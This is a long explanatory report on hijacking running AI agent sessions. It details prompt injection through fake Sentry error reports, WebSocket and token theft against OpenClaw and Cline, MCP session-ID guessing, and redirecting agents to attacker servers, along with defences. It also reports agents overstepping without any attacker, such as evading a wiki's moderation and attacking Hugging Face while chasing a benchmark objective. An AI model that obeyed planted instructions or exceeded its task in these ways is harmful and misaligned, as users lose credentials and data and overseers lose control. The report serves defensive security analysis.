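# Agentjacking: how a running AI agent session is taken over, what the attacker gains, and what limits the damage

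## What is agentjacking, and what makes up a running agent session?

Agentjacking is the takeover of an AI agent while it is running. An outsider gains control of the agent and uses the credentials and approvals that its rightful user has already given it. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands, query databases and send messages. It can work for minutes or hours without a person choosing each step. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are the best-known kind, and many of the published attacks involve them.

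"Agentjacking" is a recent term with two senses. In the sense that Tenet Security, a start-up founded by two former Cisco researchers, made known in June 2026, it means taking over an agent through something the agent reads. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) showed how an attacker could plant instructions in an error report to get a coding agent to run the attacker's code. A Tenet sales sheet also describes hiding the instruction in an email, a customer record or an entry in a document store that the agent searches, and SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) gives a similar list. In August the company applied the idea to Cloudflare and Datadog logs under a new name, as Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reported. Tenet calls this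 a new class of attack, which somewhat overstates its novelty. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* likened it to indirect prompt injection, which researchers had described well before.

The broad sense covers every way an outsider can come to direct a running session, including ways that don't involve the agent reading anything hostile. The older phrase "agent hijacking" also has a narrow and a broad sense. The US standards institute NIST defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection, while NHIMG's glossary entry *Agent Hijacking* applies it to an attacker who takes over an agent's "execution path, tool access, or session state". The broad sense is more useful to a defender, because a filter on what the agent reads doesn't stop someone who has connected directly to the agent and is giving it orders. This report uses "agentjacking" in the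 broad sense from here on.

### One session, from login to finished task

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to fix a bug that makes her company's web shop show the wrong delivery dates. She starts the agent in a terminal and logs in through her browser. The login saves a token on her laptop, a long string that the program sends with every request to the company that runs the model. Other credentials are already on the laptop, such as a key for her company's code repository and perhaps one for its cloud account. Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them.

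The program she has started is the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, holds its credentials and applies its permission rules. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a paper on how approvals go wrong, uses the same term for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The model usually runs on a remote server and only produces text, so it cannot act on her laptop directly. When she types her request, the harness combines it with the vendor's instructions, any notes stored with the project and a list of the available tools, then sends it all to the model. This combined text is the context, which is everything the model has to go on when it produces the next step.

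The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to read a file. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, carries it out on the laptop, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies with a closing message instead of another tool call.

Some tools come with the harness, such as those that edit files and run terminal commands. Others are added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. In this session, the agent uses MCP to fetch the bug ticket from the company's tracker. A customer wrote part of that ticket, so the customer's words are now in the same context as the developer's request.

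Before the agent first runs the project's tests, the harness prompts her for permission, and she picks "always allow". This is a standing approval, which lets the agent take later actions it covers without asking again. Few people would tolerate an agent without this option. Around lunchtime she checks progress from her phone and tells the agent to update the documentation as well. Her message travels over the control channel, which lets a user or program give a running agent orders, change its settings or stop it. At a terminal, the control channel is the keyboard. Once a harness also accepts orders from an editor, a web page, a phone or a chat service, the channel is a network connection that other people may be able to reach.

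She closes the laptop for a meeting and later resumes where she left off, because the harness has been saving the conversation to disk. A saved copy of some or all of a session's state is called a checkpoint. By four o'clock the agent has fixed the dates, run the tests and submitted the change for review. The login token, the "always allow" rule and the saved conversation can all remain after the task is over.

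An agent session is the whole continuing run of an agent, including its context, processes, connections, credentials and approvals. It can run without a developer at the keyboard. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents inside automation platforms such as GitHub Actions, where an event starts the session. The agent receives the event's data, the maintainer's instructions and the state of the repository, and it inherits identities, permissions and credentials from the platform. If the event is a comment by a member of the public, that person can both start the session and write part of its context.

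### From web sessions to agent sessions

Web security has dealt with hijacked sessions for decades. The web's basic protocol treats each request separately, so after a login the site gives the browser a session identifier, usually in a cookie, and then accepts requests that carry it. Anyone who obtains the identifier can act as the user without logging in, so a strong password doesn't protect against this. In October 2010, a browser extension named Firesheep made the theft almost effortless by capturing unencrypted cookies on a shared wireless network and listing the people whose sessions could be taken over. Encrypting whole sites stopped that method, but malware on the victim's own machine can still copy the cookies. Attackers took over YouTube channels this way, and Google said in October 2021 that it had restored about 4,000 accounts.

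In session fixation, the attacker picks or obtains a session identifier before the victim logs in, then tricks the victim into logging in under it, for instance with a prepared link. A site can largely prevent this by issuing a new identifier at every login.

In another family of attacks, the attacker never learns the identifier. While logged in to one site, the victim opens a page the attacker controls. That page makes the victim's browser send a request, or open a lasting connection, to the first site, and the browser may attach the victim's cookie automatically. The single-request version is called cross-site request forgery. The cookie is genuine, so the server has to check something else, such as which page the request came from.

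All of this carries over to agents that have a networked control channel, but the attacker gains more. A stolen web session gives access to one site, and the attacker has to work it request by request. An agent accepts an objective and works out the steps, across every service it can access. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes a flaw in OpenAI's Workspace Agents that the security firm Zenity Labs found and named AgentForger. Zenity presented it as a descendant of cross-site request forgery. One click on a manipulated link created a new agent under the victim's account. In Zenity's demonstration, the agent reused the connections to mail and other services that the victim had already authorised, had its approval settings switched to "Never ask", and checked every five minutes for an email with new orders from the attacker. This attack forged a session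 instead of seizing a running one, but the agent still acted with the victim's authority.

An attacker can also get into an agent session through text the agent reads. A bank's website displays the message on a payment without changing what it does next, whereas an agent may act on the message. The nearest web equivalent, though a loose one, is cross-site scripting, in which a site serves a visitor's text as though it were the site's own code. Programmers can prevent much of that because web languages have fixed rules for marking text as text. Language models have no such rule that holds reliably. According to *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the models do not inherently separate trusted instructions from hostile content in the data.

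### The confused deputy and indirect prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that has been led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. SnailSploit's *agentic ai threat landscape* traces the term to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Hardy's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the billing records were also stored. A user with no right to change those records named the billing file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote it. No permission check failed, because the compiler was allowed to write there and the operating system couldn't tell on whose behalf it was writing.

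An agent is a far more versatile deputy than a compiler, and it takes its instructions in ordinary language. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads while doing its task. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, credits Greshake and colleagues with showing that such instructions in retrieved content can change an application's behaviour and lead to data disclosure or lasting compromise. "Confused deputy" is the name for the underlying fault in the way authority works, and indirect prompt injection is one way to exploit it. The fault can also be exploited without hidden text. In the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), for example, the deputy is a server that passes requests on to other companies' services, and the attacker uses a stolen authorization code.

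Li gives an example from supercomputing, where agents have begun to manage jobs on shared machines. A user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. Somebody has tampered with the job's log, and after reading it the agent opens files in project B. Because the user is a member of project B, the system records a permitted read by a permitted account. But the agent has exceeded the authority implied by the task, which is much narrower than the authority of the account. Li points out that ordinary access controls do not usually represent the task. This is the most useful idea in the paper, which is a threat model and research agenda and reports no measurements.

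### Three routes into a session

A hijacker can influence a session through instructions, material the agent reads, or the session's own history. A different check has to fail in each case.

An attacker using the control channel gives orders where the agent expects its user's orders, and the agent fails to verify who is giving them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which Shapira and colleagues tested agents by attacking them. Someone other than the agent's owner changed their Discord display name to match the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent inferred from the name and tone that this was the owner, then deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. The impersonator persuaded the agent by writing where the owner would have written, rather than by hiding instructions in a document.

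An attacker who works through content needs no connection to the agent, only the ability to write somewhere the agent will read. Li's list of such places on supercomputers includes result files, job logs, tool descriptions, shared scratch space and messages from other agents. The harness has identified the user correctly, and the user did ask for the task, but the system fails to separate material the agent should examine from instructions it should follow. Tenet's planted error reports are an example of this kind of attack.

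An attacker can take over a session through its saved state, the files from which it will later resume. These hold the stored conversation, memory notes, settings and approvals. If an attacker can alter the files, or replace them with older or different copies, the harness may load the result as the session's genuine history. The agent need not be running when the tampering happens. The files must be both intact and up to date, because an old copy can be authentic and still contain an approval that the user has since withdrawn.

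Real attacks mix the routes. According to the security vendor PolicyLayer, an attacker who takes over an MCP session can send the agent forged tool results, which the model cannot tell from the server's real ones. That attack starts with a connection and then uses content. The Ghostjacking report in Infosecurity Magazine describes an attack in the other direction, in which a single poisoned log entry can lead to backdoors in an agent's configuration and memory that affect sessions started long after.

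### Neighbouring problems

In an account takeover, the attacker steals a password or token and opens a new session, usually from their own machine. A hijacked agent keeps working in the victim's session, often on the victim's machine, so an alarm for logins from unfamiliar devices has nothing to detect. The attacker may never hold a credential. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* stressed that Tenet's attack needed no stolen password and no breach of the target. NHIMG treats agent hijacking as the narrower term because the attacker repurposes the agent's context and delegated authority as well as its access. Hijacking can lead to account takeover if the agent sends out the tokens it can reach, because the attacker can then continue without the agent, even after the session is stopped.

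Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse, and the attacker is normally the person who writes the prompt. In agentjacking, the user is the victim, and the hijacker may not need to ask for anything a model would refuse, since reading a file and posting a comment are everyday work for a coding agent. Fendley and colleagues add that research on jailbreaks mostly assumes the attacker controls the model's input, whereas an outsider who posts a comment controls only part of it, inside a template that somebody else wrote. The model also has to produce a chain of actions that the harness will permit, not just a compliant answer. An attacker may still need a jailbreak if the model refuses one of the steps.

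An agent can also exceed its task without an outside attacker. Forrester's *intent is the new epicenter of agentic security* points out that when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they were pursuing a benchmark objective set by the evaluation itself. Headlines blur the difference between this and agentjacking. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had made between 15,000 and 18,000 autonomous edits to a small German wiki over three months while evading its moderation. "Hijack" in that title refers to what the agents did to the website, since nobody had taken over the agents themselves.

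Li and colleagues distinguish hijacked agents from "rogue" ones by arguing that authentication blocks rogue agents. That holds for an agent without valid credentials, but an agent that overreaches of its own accord may have valid ones. From the outside it can look like a hijacked agent, because a log of actions does not record whether an action followed from the user's request or from a stranger's text. Investigators therefore need to know where each piece of the context came from. Asking the user to prove their identity again may shut out an impostor on the control channel, but it does not stop an agent that overreaches while carrying out its rightful user's orders.

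## How can an attacker seize the channel that controls an agent?

A harness that accepts instructions from a web page or an editor panel often starts a small server on the user's computer to receive them. Anyone who can connect to that server and pass its checks can instruct the agent, read its conversation or change its settings. Several popular tools shipped with weak checks or none, on the assumption that nobody outside the computer could connect.

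### Why a web page can reach a service on the user's own machine

Every computer has a loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1 and also called localhost, that refers only to itself. A server that listens only on this address accepts no connections from other machines, so a stranger on the internet can't contact it directly. But the user's browser runs on the same machine as the server, and it runs scripts from the sites the user visits. A script on a hostile page can make the browser connect to localhost. The server then receives a connection from the local machine, just as it does when the user opens the tool's own page.

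Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script from one site generally cannot read another site's responses. But the policy does not cover WebSockets, the lasting two-way connections that web applications use for live updates and that agent tools use to show output as the agent produces it. When a page opens a WebSocket, the browser adds an Origin header naming the site the page came from. The server has to check this header and reject connections from untrusted sites. If it doesn't, a hostile page can send messages and read the replies, an attack called cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

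Checking the Origin header takes a few lines of code and stops hostile pages in an ordinary browser, because a page's script cannot change that header. The check does not stop other programs on the machine, which can send any Origin value.

A session token covers part of that gap. The server generates a random secret when it starts, gives it to its own page, and refuses any connection without it. A hostile page can't guess the secret, and the same-origin policy normally prevents it from reading the secret off the tool's page. But the token is a bearer token, so it stops protecting the server once an attacker obtains it.

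An attacker can get around the same-origin policy for ordinary web requests through DNS rebinding, which means pointing their own site's domain name at the local server after the page has loaded. The browser then treats the local server as part of the attacker's site, and the hostile page may be able to read the tool's page, including any secret in it. A server can block this by also checking the host name the browser requested, which will still be the attacker's.

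### OpenClaw: a stolen token that could switch off the safeguards

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source personal assistant that can read its user's messages and run commands on the user's computer. A server called the gateway controls it, and the user manages the gateway through a web page called the Control UI. After the user logs in, the browser stores a gateway token and sends it each time it connects.

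In early 2026 the security company depthfirst found a way to make the Control UI leak that token. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-25253 and has a severity of 8.8 out of 10. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the leak combined three steps that were harmless separately. The Control UI accepted and saved a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address as soon as the page loaded, and included the token in its opening message. A link that opened the victim's own Control UI with the attacker's address in it therefore sent the token to the attacker. The maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) reproduces, says the root cause was that the Control UI didn't validate the address and connected to it automatically.

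An attacker with the token could log in to the victim's gateway if it was exposed to the internet. Most people ran OpenClaw on localhost, which an attacker on another machine could not reach directly. But depthfirst's researcher found a second flaw: the gateway did not check the Origin header. A hostile page could therefore connect to the local gateway through the victim's browser and present the stolen token. The victim only had to visit the page, and the whole attack took milliseconds.

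The token had two scopes, or sets of permissions, one for administration and one for approvals. By default, OpenClaw asks the user before it runs a dangerous command, and the user can also have it run commands inside a container, isolated from the rest of the computer. The gateway managed both protections through the same interface that accepted the token, so the attacker could use the approvals scope to turn off the prompts and the administrative scope to run commands directly on the computer instead of in the container.

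The attack required no flaw in the container. The protections were designed to restrain a misbehaving agent, on the assumption that only the user would change the settings. Splitting the token's permissions across separate tokens would have helped, because a page that only sends messages doesn't need permission to change the approval rules. A sender-constrained token would also have helped, because using it requires a key that the attacker's page didn't have.

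The fix was released in version 2026.1.29, on 30 January according to The Hacker News (2026). The Control UI now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. This stops the silent leak, but it relies on the user to recognise a wrong address. Neither depthfirst nor the advisory mentions a new origin check or narrower scopes as part of the fix. According to depthfirst, the last vulnerable version was 2026.1.24-1, while the advisory and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) include every version before 2026.1.29, which is the safer assumption. For anyone who suspects a leak, depthfirst also recommends replacing the token, because a stolen copy may keep working after the upgrade. Neither depthfirst nor the advisory reports an attack on real users.

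A few weeks later, in March, GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) described another exposure of the same credentials. OpenClaw's macOS app put the shared gateway token and password into the web address it used to open the Control UI, and the page then saved the token in browser storage that scripts could read. The maintainers fixed this too, but it shows the weakness of passing a reusable administrative secret through a browser.

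### Cline Kanban: an open line to the agent's terminal

Cline, an open-source coding agent, has a Kanban web page where a developer can follow and direct several agent tasks. A server on the developer's machine connects the page to the agents. This server did not require a token, so an attacker did not need to steal one. *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026), written for the firm Oasis Security, reported that the server accepted WebSocket connections from any website the developer visited. The flaw is CVE-2026-44211.

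The server offered three connections, and none of them checked the origin or required authentication. When a page connected to one of them, the server immediately sent it a snapshot of the workspace, including file paths, task descriptions, the names of code branches and the conversation with the agent, followed by live updates. According to OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026), these updates also showed when an agent session was running and included its identifier.

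The attacker could use that identifier on another connection, which sent whatever it received to the agent's terminal as though the developer had typed it. The attacker could then submit a request that had the agent run a command of their choice. The remaining connection let any page end a running task.

The data leak worked whenever the Kanban server was running, while the terminal attack also needed an active agent session. A default setting made the terminal attack worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* noted that Cline came with a "bypass permissions" flag switched on, so the agent ran commands without asking about each one. Oasis sensibly recommended turning it off, but that may not stop an attacker who controls the terminal, because the attacker can probably answer any approval prompts that appear there.

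The advisory recommends that the server check the origin of each connection, require a random secret generated at startup, and verify that terminal connections come from the genuine Kanban page.

Layani's post gives the flaw a severity score of 9.7, and the public advisory gives it 9.6. According to the published ratings behind the advisory's score, an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty and no account, but the victim must do something, such as visit a page. The effect on secrecy, integrity and availability is rated high. Layani's post doesn't show how Oasis reached 9.7. Both scores count as critical, so the difference shouldn't affect how anyone responds.

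The larger gap between Cline's 9.6 and OpenClaw's 8.8 is also less significant than it looks. The published ratings for the two flaws are identical except for scope, which records whether a flaw in one component does harm beyond that component's own area of authority. The assessors decided that Cline's flaw did and OpenClaw's did not, but in both cases the attacker could run commands on the victim's computer.

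Sources appear to disagree about a patch because they cite version numbers from two different packages. The faulty server is in the kanban package, which Oasis tested at version 0.1.59. Layani and Infosecurity Magazine both report a fix in kanban 0.1.66. GitLab and OSV filed the flaw under the cline package, which contains the command-line program that starts the server. As of mid-June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026) listed all cline versions up to 2.13.0 as affected and no solution as available. The databases' upper limit probably comes from the advisory, which lists cline 2.13.0 as the version on the test machine.

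Most likely, kanban 0.1.66 contains the fix and the database entries for cline never recorded it. Upgrading cline may not replace an old copy of kanban, so developers should check which version of kanban is installed. Automated scanners that rely on the database entries could also miss a separately installed copy of kanban. Neither Layani nor the advisory reports attacks outside the researchers' own demonstration.

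### When the browser belongs to the agent

An origin check is based on the assumption that the browser belongs to a person. But many agents now operate their own browsers on the same machine as the services that control them. In June, Microsoft (2026) demonstrated AutoJack, an attack that exploits this setup in AutoGen Studio, a research tool for building and testing groups of agents.

Microsoft's researchers built a simple agent that summarised web pages, ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio, and gave it the address of a hostile page. When the agent opened the page, a script on it connected to the part of AutoGen Studio that starts MCP servers. AutoGen Studio then launched a program of the attacker's choosing, a calculator in the demonstration, under the developer's account. Once the page was open, the attack did not depend on persuading the model to do anything.

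One of the three weaknesses the attack combined was that AutoGen Studio accepted connections with a localhost origin. According to Microsoft, everything the agent's browser loads "inherits the localhost identity". This explanation is incomplete, because a browser normally puts the site a page came from in the Origin header, wherever the browser is running. Microsoft does not explain why AutoGen Studio didn't reject the hostile page based on its own origin. Origin checks can still fail with other tools, because if an agent can run a script that makes network connections, the script can set the Origin header to any value.

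AutoGen Studio's login check skipped the MCP connections because the designers intended the code behind those connections to do its own checking, but nobody wrote that check. Turning on login therefore protected the rest of the application but left these connections open. AutoGen Studio also took the name of the program to launch from the connection request and had no list of permitted programs.

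After the report, the maintainers required the normal login check for MCP connections. They also stopped accepting program details in the connection request. The server now stores those details itself and rejects any connection with an unknown identifier.

AutoJack put at risk only developers who had built a pre-release version of AutoGen Studio from the main branch of its source code after the MCP feature was added and before the fix. Microsoft inspected the published version, 0.4.2.2, and found that it did not contain the MCP connection, although one passage in Microsoft's post describes the login gap as present in the released package. The post describes a controlled demonstration and no real attacks.

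Microsoft's main advice is to authenticate every control service, even one that listens only on localhost, and to run the agent's browser under a separate account or in a separate container or virtual machine. A later case involved an agent that ran in a virtual machine. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reported in November 2026 that the security firm NebuSec had broken into Muse, Meta's cloud-hosted assistant, with a single web page. Muse used a browser to turn pages into documents, and exporting the hostile page let the researchers run code where the agent ran. They could then read and alter the user's conversations and stored memories. By exploiting further flaws, they took full control of the user's virtual machine and gained access to credentials that Muse was supposed to keep from the agent, but they did not demonstrate access to any other user's machine.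 Meta fixed the flaws before publication, and there was no sign that attackers had exploited them.

Coding assistants also have built-in browsers so that the agent can preview a project. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reported in October that the firm Forever Security had found that vendors relaxed ordinary browser rules to allow this. Claude Desktop and VS Code limited a local page to reading its own project folder, but did not apply the limit to background scripts that the page could start. Codex had no such limit, and one click on a file in a rigged project was enough for the page to read the rest of the disk. If a harness keeps the token for its control channel in a file, a page with that access can read the token.

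Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October. Microsoft and Anthropic had declined Forever's reports because users must first agree to trust a project folder, although Anthropic accepted another firm's report filed a day later. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, argued that the trust prompt protects nobody, because an assistant is unusable in a folder the user hasn't trusted. In Forever's test, the attack collected login keys and developer tokens.

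### Stolen and guessable MCP session identifiers

The connections between an agent and its outside tools can have their own sessions. Until July 2026, an MCP server could give each client a session identifier and use it to recognise later requests. As with a web session, anyone else who learned or predicted the identifier could try to impersonate the client.

JFrog, a software security company, found an extreme case in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to a framework for building web applications. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains that the server used each session's memory address as its identifier. Programs routinely reuse memory they have finished with, so an attacker could open and close many sessions, record the identifiers, and wait for the server to give the same ones to other people.

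The attacker could then send requests under a victim's identifier. The server sent the answers to the victim's client, mixed in with answers to the victim's own requests. Clients usually match answers to requests by number, but many number their requests in ascending order, so an attacker could try a run of low numbers until one matched. JFrog demonstrated this with a Claude client, changing the information the agent received without giving it an order or altering the model. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude recommended the one the attacker had chosen and dropped the genuine answer.

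The attack required network access to the server and a particular older connection method. JFrog scored it 6.8, a medium severity. To fix the flaw, it recommends an identifier with at least 128 bits of randomness, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. An attacker making a billion guesses a second against a server with a million live sessions would need about ten million billion years, on average, to find the first match. JFrog also advises clients to use unpredictable numbers for their requests and to reject anything that doesn't match. JFrog's formal advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), lists no mitigation for oatpp-mcp itself.

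A long, random session identifier prevents guessing, but it can still leak through a log or an error message. The MCP rules therefore forbid servers to treat a session as proof of identity, and require servers that implement authorization to verify every incoming request. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* explains how to do this. The server records which user created each session, compares that with the credential on every request, and ends the session when the credential expires or the user logs out. It also ends every session after a fixed time, for example 15 to 60 minutes, even if the session is in constant use. With these checks, an attacker who steals only the identifier cannot use it.

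The newest version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, removes the session identifier. Its changelog lists the end of protocol-level sessions as the first major change (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so the server doesn't have to store them from an earlier handshake. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that session identifiers were already optional. According to the announcement, operators can now spread requests across many servers without keeping each client attached to the same one (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

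This prevents attacks on the protocol's own identifiers on servers that have moved to the new version. Some servers still need to remember things between requests, such as which shopping basket or database transaction the agent is working on. They now issue a reference, called a handle, which the agent sends back as an ordinary part of a tool call. If a handle were predictable and the server accepted it without checking whose it was, much of the old problem would return. Handles also create a new risk because, as part of a tool call, they normally pass through the model's context, where hostile text might get the agent to reveal a handle or swap it for another. The advice to tie a session to its user also applies to handles.

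### When the login is genuine

Origin checks and tokens establish that a message came through the right page with the right credential, so an attacker who controls that page passes both. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described such an attack on Claude Dispatch in November 2026. Dispatch was a feature that let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, the agent on their computer.

The attacker in this case has a malicious browser extension with permission to act on the Claude website. Many extensions can read and click on the pages a user visits. Forever's test extension sent four prepared messages through the user's logged-in session and clicked the "Allow" buttons as they appeared. Claude did not install an unfamiliar package at first, so the extension sent a reassuring reply in the user's name, and Claude then installed it. The affected computer could be different from the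 one with the extension, so someone who signed in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop could expose the laptop through their browser at home.

There was no evidence that the person at the keyboard wanted the command to run. Clicking "Allow" on a web page doesn't prove it when an extension can do the clicking. A confirmation on the receiving computer, outside the browser, would be much harder to fake, although it would make working remotely less convenient. Forever reported the flaw in May, and Anthropic accepted it as valid and decided to retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman argues that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork have the same weakness by design, and promised to explain this separately. The attack he describes is Forever's own demonstration.

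A hijacker can also take over an agent by answering in place of the model. The harness carries out the tool calls that the model's server returns, so whoever runs that server can direct the agent. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reported that researchers at Forever did this to Claude Code. They planted a file that asked the agent to change a setting, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway. The new setting sent the agent's requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's.

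Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but it made this one in about half of the tests. Each redirected request carried the user's login token, which the researchers copied and used to take over the account. The next time the agent started in that folder, their server could impersonate the model and tell the agent to run commands outside the sandbox. In about a fifth of the tests, the agent also started a helper that immediately connected to their server and let them run code in the same session.

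Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the harness connects securely to whatever server its settings name. Some companies do run gateways of this kind, so a vendor can't simply remove the setting. But the vendor could make the harness send the login token only to the vendor's own servers, and store the setting where the agent can't write to it.

### What is known about real attacks

Most of what is publicly known about seized control channels comes from researchers who attacked their own machines. Forever began studying the Downloads folder after finding a real planted file on a customer's computer, but that file was aimed at Codex and tried to install a malicious package rather than redirect the agent. The oatpp-mcp flaw's record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that found no exploitation. CISA entered the assessment within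 half an hour of the flaw's publication, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

The closest thing to a confirmed case comes from the security firm Mandiant. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026), an attacker took over an active coding-assistant session at a software company and later spread a worm through about 100 of its code repositories. Mandiant's public account does not explain whether the attacker got in through a control channel, a stolen credential, something the assistant read or another route. The case confirms that criminals hijack running sessions, but it does not show which of these defences failed.

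There may also be few reports of attacks on control channels because victims don't notice them. Layani observed that a developer under attack through Cline would have seen nothing unusual. If a harness records the attacker's message as the user's, an investigator can't identify the attack from the conversation log either. They would need a record of each connection to the control server, including its origin and the credential used, and a server that never checked these probably didn't log them.

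## How can text that an agent reads turn its session against the user?

Planting text where an agent will read it is often easier than seizing the agent's control channel, because many services deliberately accept text from the public, such as error reports, support tickets and comments. Companies increasingly want agents to handle these submissions.

### Why a model can mistake data for orders

When the harness assembles the context, it marks where the vendor's instructions end, where the user's request begins and which passages came from a tool. The model receives the text and markers as one sequence of words and word fragments, and it produces the next step from the whole sequence. Developers train models to follow the user's text and treat instructions in tool results with caution, but this training only makes the right behaviour more likely, and nothing in the model enforces it.

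A program can avoid this mix-up with a database by sending the command and a visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for data, so to make sense of an error report, it has to process it the same way it processes a request.

People often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, so better labels wouldn't solve the problem. A project's notes explain how to install it, and a bug ticket may say how to reproduce the bug. A developer who asks an agent to fix an error expects it to find out what needs doing and then do it. A planted suggestion can look identical to a genuine one, and the agent usually has no way to check who wrote it.

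The resulting action looks authorised in each system's records. Suppose an agent reads a planted error report and runs the command in it. The error tracker records a report that arrived with a valid key. The tracker's MCP server records a query made with the developer's own credential. The laptop's operating system records a program that the harness started under the developer's account, as it may do hundreds of times a day. Each record is accurate, but none shows that a stranger proposed the command.

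Tenet calls this the "Authorized Intent Chain", and it overstates how well the attack evades defences. The Hacker News (2026) quotes its claim that the attack gets past firewalls, access controls and the software that watches laptops for malicious behaviour "because there is nothing malicious to detect". Tenet's test code was harmless by design, so it gave those tools little to find. A real thief's code would have to read credentials and send them to an unfamiliar server, which some monitoring tools look for. Tenet now advises companies to block outbound connections by default, so it evidently thinks at least one network control works.

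### Tenet's fake error reports

Sentry collects error reports from running software. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report with a key that identifies the project. The key, called a DSN, is in the page's code, where any visitor can find it. Sentry intends the key to be public. It only lets someone send reports, so a stranger who has it can't read the project's errors.

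But the stranger can submit fake errors. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, the sender controls almost everything in the report, including the message, the tags and the details of the affected user. Before developers used agents, a fake report mostly wasted their time.

Many developers now connect a coding agent to Sentry through Sentry's MCP server. Tenet wrote a fake error containing a "Resolution" section, formatted to match the server's own guidance. When a developer asked the agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetched the fake error, treated the false guidance as Sentry's, and downloaded and ran a package that Tenet had published. The package ran on the developer's machine with all the developer's privileges. Tenet reported that the attack worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

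The package was built to prove that it had run, but not to steal anything. According to HEAL Security, it looked for sensitive material in the developer's environment, checked the sizes of files that hold cloud and container settings, and inspected the network interfaces. It then sent a summary to Tenet's server and labeled the traffic as a responsible-disclosure security scan.

### What Tenet counted

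Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys would let a stranger submit fake error reports. Its researchers collected the keys from website code, public code repositories and internet-wide scans. Of these organisations, 71 were on a list of the million most popular sites. The count includes organisations that have not connected an agent to Sentry, where a fake report would have no agent to hijack. The number at risk could therefore be much smaller, though it could also be larger, since Tenet presumably did not find every key.

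"More than 100" is a count of successes, but accounts differ on what was counted. Tenet Security wrote that it "saw 100+ agents act on injected errors", and HEAL Security refers to more than 100 confirmed executions. TechSpective (2026) gives the figure as more than 100 organisations' agents, one of them at a company worth roughly $250 billion. The Hacker News says Tenet tested more than 100 organisations. These can't all be the same quantity. If 85% of the organisations tested ran the code, and more than 100 organisations ran it, Tenet must have tested about 119 or more. If Tenet tested just over 100, fewer than 90 ran it.

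It is even less clear what the 85% measures. The Hacker News describes it as the success rate "against injected errors" across several popular assistants, which suggests that it is the share of Tenet's planted errors that led an agent to run the code. The Next Web says only that the rate came from controlled tests. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) applies it to tests across more than 100 organisations, while another article by Callahan gives it as the rate against Claude Code alone. The news site Forkast, which published both, credits them to a "mind", probably an AI writer, so the discrepancy may be a mistake. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent.

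The 85% is probably the chance that an agent runs the code once it has read the fake error report, rather than the success rate of attacks on unsuspecting companies. Tenet learned of a success when the package contacted its server, but the server received nothing if a developer never asked an agent about the error, or if the agent read the report and refused. To calculate a failure rate, Tenet needed to know when an agent had read the report, which requires a laboratory or the organisation's cooperation. The chance that a fake report sent to a randomly chosen company succeeds must be lower, because somebody there has to have connected an agent and asked it about the error.

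It is unclear whether the organisations had agreed to take part. Propelex says they were "consenting". HEAL Security and The Hacker News do not mention consent, and Infosecurity Magazine calls the organisations "real-world targets". Tenet's own announcement describes hijacking agents "in the wild" using only public interfaces. The label on the package's traffic also fits an unannounced test somewhat better, since organisations that had agreed to a test would have less need for an explanation, though careful testers might add one anyway.

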